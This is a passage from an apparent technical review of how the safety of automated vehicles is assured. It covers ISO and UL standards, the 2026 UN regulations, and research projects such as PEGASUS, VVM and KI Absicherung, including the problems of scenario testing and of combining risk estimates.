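Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten approaches have substantial shortcomings or missing steps and that none can fully replace road testing. They describe their ratings as subjective. The car-parts supplier Continental funded the work, but the conclusion runs against its interest because a supplier would gain from shorter tests.

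### What the standards require and leave open

Most safety cases for automated cars draw on five documents. These describe what the developer should consider, but none specifies how many cut-ins a perception test must include.

| Document | What the developer has to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Identify hazards from electrical and electronic faults, rate them by severity, exposure and controllability, and apply stricter methods to the worst | Failure rates for software, although it gives numerical targets for random hardware faults |
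| ISO 21448 | Find weaknesses in a system that works as designed, set an acceptance criterion, test known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the system in use | The criterion, the confidence level and the amount of testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for components that use AI, manage their training and test data, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable | Acceptable error rates and the size of the data sets |
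| ISO/TS 5083 | Apply safety principles to the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system | The amount of road testing |
| UL 4600 | Write a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and pitfalls, have it independently assessed, and track whether its claims hold in service | The thresholds for passing |

ISO 21448 comes closest to a calculation, but it lets the developer choose the principle behind it. The developer may aim for a risk no higher than that of an existing system, for more benefit than harm, or for the lowest risk that is reasonably possible. Two companies could both follow the standard even if one accepts a breach in 1 out of 100,000 cut-ins and the other accepts 1 in a million. The first would need 300,000 recordings without a breach, and the second would need 3 million.

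A draft of ISO/TS 5083, which Betschinske and colleagues quote, suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. This avoids the unachievable test distances that the usual calculation gives, but it is a weak safety argument because a driver supervises a Level 2 system.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. It needed two because countries regulate cars under different treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members mostly approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according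 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The draft of the global regulation from January 2026 shows what a manufacturer has to provide:

- Safety management system: the company needs processes for controlling risk from development until the vehicles leave service, with regular internal and external audits.
- Testing: the manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and has to show that its simulation tools are credible.
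- Safety case: claims, arguments and evidence must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Someone independent has to review them.
- Monitoring in service: the manufacturer investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses what it learns to update its list of hazards.
- Data recorder: each vehicle stores safety-related data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.

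The draft also contains requirements for how the car drives, but they are not numerical. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. After a crash, the car must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs otherwise, according to comments on the draft by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States. That rule would have prohibited the Cruise car from making the movement that dragged a pedestrian.

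Besides reading the documents, authorities may run their own confirmatory tests, although the draft leaves this to each country. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would clarify that if the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or a confirmatory test, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system played a part, show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

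A definition can change how much a safety case must cover. In May, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts then asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour in an annex, and the experts postponed the question.

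For the cut-in, a manufacturer would have to explain why its planner, perception and simulator are good enough, but the rules don't specify how good they must be. One authority might accept 30,000 clean recordings, while another might ask for 300,000.

### When the rules take effect

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But two weeks after the vote, Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* that nobody had confirmed the timing.

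The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or that declare they will not apply it from that date.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has no comparable date for taking effect on the road, because it applies to cars in a country only once that country has changed its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each country then begins its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that finds it can't do so explains why in writing.

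### American and Chinese standards

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated system must drive. Existing safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and many date from when every car had a driver. In *Technical Translation Research* (2025), NHTSA asked for comments on a project that examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, particularly automated ones.

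American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether their cars comply. A safety case doesn't fit this model, because someone has to judge whether its argument is convincing. Sidley therefore thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, although the text may influence what American regulators expect. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In March, NHTSA (2026) sought to extend its crash-reporting programme for three years, with reduced requirements.

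China is preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese version contains additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse much of its safety case in China, but will have to meet extra requirements.

### Approval by argument or by fixed criteria

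Supporters of approval by argument point out that automated vehicles and the situations they meet vary widely. A city robotaxi and a motorway lorry need different evidence, and a fixed list of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of. Such a list would probably have left out the flooded streets, smoke and emergency scenes of 2026. Developers can also tune a car to pass tests they know in advance.

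Fixed criteria can also be wrong, and amending an international regulation is harder than correcting the argument in a safety case. The first model driver in UN Regulation 157 often brakes later than real drivers do, so an authority that relied only on it would excuse collisions that attentive people avoid.

Critics of safety cases say nobody can tell when the argument is good enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft UN rules never define "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could face endless demands for more tests. It adds that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. A fixed test avoids these problems. Any laboratory can stage a cut-in at 20 metres and repeat it with another manufacturer's car, and the public can understand the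 result.

The Alliance's position is less consistent than this suggests. It criticises the comparison with a competent and careful driver because nobody can measure it, but prefers the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. It also calls the draft too prescriptive where the draft is specific, as in its requirements for simulation tools and the staff who use them. Despite its objections, it supported adoption of the global regulation. Its point about capacity is stronger, since an authority without specialists has to rely on the manufacturer's own account.

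Authorities could combine the two approaches by keeping fixed criteria as minimum requirements, such as the one Regulation 157 already sets for cut-ins, and using the safety case for everything these criteria don't cover. They could also require every safety case to state, for each critical assumption, the number of independent cases, the number of breaches and the confidence level. A reviewer would then see the 1 in 10,000 from the perception test beside the simulated 1 in a million. Someone would still have to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, which is both a political and a technical choice.

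There is time to add such requirements. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to both sets of UN rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. It also lists proposals from October 2026 that identify generating evidence for safety cases as needing more work. These proposals would also require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as the robotaxi breakdown in Wuhan.

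## Research projects that joined the disciplines

A safety case for the cut-in combines a proof about the planner, a crash rate from simulation and an error rate from perception tests, and usually a different team produces each. Several publicly funded projects have brought these teams together to build one method. The partners' reports describe what they connected and what they didn't.

### PEGASUS on the motorway

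PEGASUS ran from January 2016 to June 2019 and developed a way to test a Level 3 motorway system. The partners wanted to settle how good such a system has to be and how a developer can show that it is good enough. BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, gives the budget as €34.5 million, including €16.3 million from the economics ministry.

Engineers collected recordings of motorway traffic in a database and described them as scenarios with ranges of values. The supplier Bosch built models of radar and camera errors for use in simulators. BASt's researchers studied how traffic density affects a driver's takeover on motorways near Cologne and Bonn. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which coordinated the project, set out to measure human performance from recordings of everyday driving and simulator studies. DLR's *PEGASUS* describes this as the basis for judging the machine. Göhner,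 Löcklin and Weyrich, in *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode*, summarise the result as five main steps that lead to a safety argument.

The test cases did not use the takeover research. In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues explain that the use cases left out takeovers and misuse because these raise separate problems, such as misunderstandings between driver and car. A developer could therefore use the method to test how the car handles the cut-in, but not what happens if, a few seconds later, the car asks a distracted passenger to drive.

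### How a test result can mislead the safety argument

PEGASUS sorted its tests by three purposes, and the same result counts differently for each:

| Purpose of the test | If the car passes | If the car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the car reduces existing risks | Supports the argument | Counts against it |
| Compare the car with human drivers | Supports the argument | No effect |
| Look for new risks that automation creates | No effect | Counts against it |

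Speh and colleagues point out that one scenario can be used both to compare the system with a human driver and to find new risks. Suppose a car cuts in so close that a human driver would also have hit it. A tester making only the comparison would give the collision no weight. But if the software had also lost track of the other car for a second, the collision reveals a new risk and should count against the system.

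They then examined each step of the method for two kinds of error. "Unused evidence" is a result that the argument needed but nobody produced. "Unfounded evidence" is a result that doesn't support the claim the tester used it for. The filter that picks out critical recordings can cause both. If it labels a dangerous cut-in as harmless, nobody tests it and a failure may go unnoticed. It can also label a harmless cut-in as dangerous, in which case passing the test is wrongly counted as evidence that the car can handle dangerous ones.

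The same filter cannot find the new risks that automation creates. For example, an empty road under a bridge looks harmless in a recording and becomes dangerous only when an automated car brakes for the bridge's shadow.

Every step was open to at least one of the two errors. Speh and colleagues judge the method coherent overall, but conclude that it could systematically accept systems with unacceptable risks if engineers don't deal with these weaknesses. Their ratings are qualitative, so they show where errors can enter but not how often they do.

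The comparison with human drivers was the hardest part to extend to new scenarios. Engineers can vary the gap and the speeds in one recorded cut-in to create many test cases, but they then need to know how a person would have coped with each one. Speh and colleagues report that the project's partners did not know enough about human performance to generalise in this way, so they could not use varied scenarios for the comparison. Some of the project's researchers studied drivers and others generated scenarios, but they lacked a driver model that would have let the scenario researchers use the findings about drivers.

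### Choosing between simulator and track

PEGASUS also tried to establish which tests should be run in a simulator and which need a real car. Bosch commissioned an institute at the Technical University of Braunschweig, which described each test method by which of its parts are real, emulated or simulated. The engineer describes a test's requirements in the same terms, excludes the methods that are not valid for that test and picks the cheapest of the rest. The institute worked through a simple cut-in as an example.

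To exclude the invalid methods, the engineer has to know, for example, whether a simulated radar is accurate enough for this cut-in. Speh and colleagues state that no measures of validity existed for sensor models, simulations or emulators, and that PEGASUS could not conclusively resolve the question. The engineer therefore still has to judge which methods are valid, although the procedure was supposed to replace that judgement.

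### Checking whether the parts fitted together

In March 2018, PEGASUS sent a questionnaire to the leaders of its 32 sub-packages. It asked what each group needed from the others, what it would deliver, in which format and by when. The leaders had four weeks to reply. These are the replies by late November:

| Part of the project | Sub-packages | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis and quality measures | 13 | 7 |
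| Development processes | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 16 |

Nearly everyone who replied left out the links between the elements of the overall method, which the organisers considered important. The organisers had planned several rounds of questions but ran out of time.

Few of the testing groups replied, so with about seven months of the project left, the people responsible for integration could not check whether scenarios, measures and tests fitted together. The missing replies don't prove that the groups were unconnected, because some had not started work and engineers often ignore forms even when they talk to one another every week.

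Bosch's own specialists reviewed the finished method and raised three objections to using the scenario database as evidence:

- Nobody had defined how much data is enough, or of what kind. One reviewer asked whether 10 million kilometres up and down a single motorway, the A81, would do.
- Automated cars keep a longer gap than people do, so other drivers will probably cut in more often. If they do so twice as often, a car with the same crash rate per cut-in has twice as many of these crashes per kilometre.
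- Taking the lowest and highest value of each variable creates combinations that don't exist. The shortest recorded gap and the highest recorded closing speed may never have occurred together.

The second objection is the most serious for the simulation methods described earlier, because they take the frequency of each cut-in from recordings of human driving, and the automated car changes that frequency.

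The partners also presented the method to the transport ministry, BASt and, for part of the discussions, the vehicle approval authority. They learnt that the authorities could not simply adopt the method's modules for type approval. Speh and colleagues credit PEGASUS with a common vocabulary and shared interfaces between companies, even though some planned results, including a measure of safety, were not achieved. They helped to build the method, so their evaluation is not independent, but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

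### Learning a scenario catalogue from traffic data

While PEGASUS was running, Damm, a computer scientist, and Galbas, an engineer at Bosch, proposed a more mathematical way to build its scenario catalogue. Damm and Galbas (2018), in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, combine machine learning with formal methods in four steps:

1. Start with a list of known hazards, such as a wet road.
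2. Search a traffic database for accidents that the list doesn't explain. If cars left a bend on some wet days but not on others, refine "wet road" to "enough water for the tyres to lose contact".
3. Repeat until the probability of having missed a relevant hazard falls below a chosen limit.
4. Generate scenarios that combine the hazards with different road users and traffic situations, and test the car in them.

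The researchers use statistical model checking to judge the results. The computer draws random runs from a probabilistic model and checks each against a formally stated property. If no run violates the property, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation. Unlike ordinary model checking, this method can handle very large models, but it gives a probability instead of a proof.

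Damm and Galbas claim this confidence only for traffic that matches the distributions in the database. They first assume that the car perceives everything correctly, then learn the conditions in which each type of sensor fails. The second step needs data about the weaknesses of particular products, which carmakers and suppliers treat as trade secrets. Damm and Galbas hoped to use field data to learn descriptions that were precise enough for an approval authority but did not reveal those secrets.

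### VVM in city traffic

VVM, the successor to PEGASUS, moved from motorways to cities and from testing to the whole development process. Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute, led the work on a reference structure for the safety case. Its *Joint project on verification and validation methods completed* describes four years of work with 21 partners from industry, research and testing bodies. A companion project, SET Level, developed the simulation methods, and Mosebach (2022) shows how SET Level engineers assigned simulation tasks to the layers of VVM's safety argument.

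VVM's *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (2024) distinguishes three views of what a car does. For the cut-in, they might be:

- Required behaviour: the car avoids any vehicle that cuts in at least 20 metres ahead and holds its speed.
- Specified behaviour: the planner brakes at 4 m/s² within half a second.
- Real behaviour: the finished car does whatever it does on the road.

A difference between the first two suggests a faulty specification, such as Uber's, which did not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. A difference between the last two may come from a software error or from brakes that act more slowly than modeled. So specialists in law, planning and road testing can each see which difference they have to eliminate.

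VVM also aims for all teams to work from one set of core scenarios. Previously, the teams that analysed hazards, designed the system and tested it could each use a different scenario model, so one team could miss a hazard that another had identified. Engineers check the shared set against new road recordings. If a recorded situation fits none of the core scenarios, the set is incomplete.

The position paper claims that the approach makes it possible to "convincingly prove the safety" of an automated driving system. This claim is too strong, given the open questions the paper lists. The partners had applied their methods for specifying behaviour to a limited number of example scenarios, and had considered the link between this behaviour and the car's technical design only in outline. They still needed a way to combine the risks from separate scenarios into one figure for the whole operational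 design domain.

### Why the risks are hard to add up

The basic formula for combining scenarios is simple:

crashes per kilometre = f₁·p₁ + f₂·p₂ + … + fₙ·pₙ

Here f is how often a scenario occurs per kilometre, and p is the probability that it ends in a crash. Suppose there are 100 core scenarios, each occurring once in 100 kilometres, and tests have shown that each ends in a crash at most once in 10,000 times. Each scenario then contributes at most one crash per million kilometres. Together they allow up to one crash per 10,000 kilometres, which no authority would accept, even though each result looked respectable on its own.

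A second problem is that if each of the 100 limits has 95% confidence, several may be wrong. To be 95% sure that all 100 hold, the developer can test each at 99.95% confidence, which takes about two and a half times as many clean cases.

This sum is an upper limit on the true crash rate, which may be far lower. The formula also assumes that the scenarios don't overlap. Otherwise, a cut-in on a wet road would count both as a cut-in and as a wet-road scenario. VVM requires core scenarios without overlap for its model, but in real traffic a car may cut in just as a lorry ahead brakes, and the combination can be more dangerous than either event alone. VVM warns that testing combinations of individually improbable events would quickly exceed any realistic test budget.

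### KI Absicherung and the pedestrian detector

KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") approached safety from the neural network, whereas PEGASUS and VVM started from the traffic situation. *KI Absicherung*, a summary of the project, gives a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million in funding, and lists 24 partners and four external partners. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) reports that the project began in summer 2019 and involved carmakers, suppliers, technology companies and research institutes. They presented their safety argument in Berlin in June 2022.

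The project brought machine-learning researchers together with safety engineers because, as fortiss' *KI Absicherung* explains, established safety processes do not transfer easily to machine learning. Safety engineers expect to trace each requirement to a part of the design, but nobody can identify the part of a trained network that recognises a pedestrian in a raincoat. Pedestrian detection was a good shared task because, as Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* notes, the car relies on detected objects to decide whether to brake or change its path.

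*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) lists known weaknesses of neural networks used for perception in automated vehicles and pairs each with possible remedies. Such a list gives safety engineers and machine-learning researchers a way to work together. The engineers can use the weaknesses as headings in a safety case, and the researchers can supply evidence under each.

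The list in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches* leaves open when a remedy has dealt with a concern sufficiently, because many remedies have settings without a single correct value, and often nobody can derive a pass mark by analysis. In SMIRK, for example, the monitor's cutoff seemed to work well until the tests included a construction worker. If a safety engineer asks for the right cutoff, the machine-learning team may be able to propose a sensible value but not derive it.

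### What logic can add to the argument for a detector

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) tried to close this gap by applying logic to the safety argument for an object detector. The approach works, but only if someone first defines safety and specifies how to measure it.

Suppose, for example, that "safe" means the box the software reports always covers the whole pedestrian. If the box never falls short by more than 20 centimetres, it follows by logic alone that enlarging every box by 20 centimetres makes it safe. The engineers still need data to establish the 20-centimetre limit, and they have to justify the definition of "safe", because a box that covers the pedestrian is no help if it appears a second too late.

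Moving from logic to probability proved harder. Some safety engineers rate their confidence in each piece of evidence and combine the ratings with Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining degrees of belief. According to the 2021 analysis, the resulting figure is only a claim, or at best an upper bound. If an engineer is 90% confident in each of two independent subclaims, the combined figure is 81%. This assumes that the subclaims together imply the main claim, so any doubt about that implication lowers the figure further.

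### Human behaviour in formal models and simulations

VeHICaL, a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, combined formal methods and control engineering with models of human behaviour. Its researchers worked on Scenic, the scenario language used in the track experiment by Fremont and colleagues. A single short Scenic program could describe a scenario for both the simulator and the track, which removed one source of difference between their results. The experiment combined formal methods with physical testing, but its pedestrian was a dummy with preset movements, so it did not include a model of how a person decides to cross.

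Two EU projects have worked on gaps that PEGASUS and VVM left. i4Driving concentrated on models of human drivers for simulation. Such models could estimate how a person would handle a cut-in that nobody has recorded, an estimate PEGASUS lacked. SUNRISE worked on a shared framework for safety assurance, so that companies and authorities in different countries could use the same steps and scenarios. VALU3S, another European project, covered methods for checking the safety and security of automated systems, including systems other than cars.

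### When a proof, a simulation and an experiment disagree

Most of these projects pass results along a chain, from recordings to scenarios to tests to the safety argument. Corroborative verification instead applies methods from several disciplines to the same requirement. Webster and colleagues (2020) developed it for a robot that hands an object to a person, not for driving. They checked the handover requirements with a formal model, a simulation and experiments with a real robot.

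Agreement among the three results increases confidence in each of them. If they disagree, the engineers look for the cause, correct the faulty model or test, and repeat the comparison. An experiment can thus lead them to correct a proof, and they can trace an odd experimental result to a fault in the test equipment.

In a hypothetical application of the method to driving, a proof based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes a response time of half a second and requires a gap of 87 metres for the cut-in. The simulation's result matches because it uses the same response time. On the track, the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act, and the car stops later than predicted. Comparing the proof with the simulation would not have revealed this error. The engineers correct the response time to 0.8 seconds in both models, which raises the required gap to about 101 metres.

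The methods may agree and still share a mistaken assumption, as two simulators can. If the proof, the simulation and the track test all give the planner the other car's exact position, none of them can reveal a perception failure. Comparing the methods is also harder for driving, because a research team can safely repeat a handover many times but not a near-collision at 25 m/s.

### Words and interfaces

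The disciplines often use the same word for different things. A formal-methods researcher calls a planner "verified" when it has a proof, while a test engineer may use the word when it has passed its test cases. After several years of joint work on safety, VVM names a definition of the term as the first of its six challenges. At one point in its English text, VVM promises to make "security" explainable where the context calls for safety, probably because the German word *Sicherheit* covers both. The distinction matters to engineers because protecting a car from hackers and preventing it from hitting a pedestrian require different specialists.

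The same cut-in can have a gap of 20 metres in one database and 12 in another, depending on when engineers measure it, as the example from UN Regulation 157 showed. If a perception team passes on the 20-metre figure and a simulation team assumes it was measured at the moment when the gap was actually 12 metres, the simulated test will be much too easy.

Researchers recognised this problem as early as October 2018, when about 50 specialists from Germany and the United States met in Washington. DLR's *Societal and Technological Research Challenges for Highly Automated Road Transportation Systems* records that they wanted a common scenario language with an unambiguous meaning, and simulation models that also reproduce how sensors fail. PEGASUS helped by using shared formats for roads, scenarios and sensor data. But a shared format only ensures that two programs can read the same file, not that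 they interpret it in the same way. In 2024, VVM was still calling for standard formats and metrics across the whole tool chain.

### Private data and short-lived projects

Companies have good reasons to keep their data private, since a list of the conditions in which a radar fails would help competitors and could help a lawyer after a crash. The Washington workshop asked for ways to share typical perception failures without revealing trade secrets. Synthetic data are one way around the problem. KI Absicherung gave a synthetic dataset to a sister project, KI Data Tooling, which could then start work before it had generated its own. However, synthetic images can't show how often a particular company's sensor fails in real spray.

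A scenario database also needs somebody to maintain it after the funding ends. New kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change and drivers get used to automated cars. The record of PEGASUS and its successor suggests that this problem is harder to solve than the technical ones:

- In 2018, the Washington workshop recommended open databases of traffic and scenarios, maintained by an independent organisation.
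- As PEGASUS ended in 2019, its partners were still discussing the future of their database. Speh and colleagues mention its continuation in the next project as a possibility.
- In 2024, after that next project had ended too, VVM suggested that an independent body might run such a database, on the model of GIDAS, Germany's accident database.

The VVM project expects that repeating every test after each update would make automated cars uneconomic, so developers would have to renew only the parts of the safety case's evidence that the update affects. For that they need to know which claim depends on which recording, and they can't get this information from a research consortium once it has dissolved.

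Results have lasted better where a permanent institution took them over. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 paper by eleven companies, became a starting point for ISO/TS 5083, which ISO can revise. The University of York's Assuring Autonomy programme produced AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's developers followed. Both are guidance documents, which are much cheaper to keep up to date than a database of real traffic.
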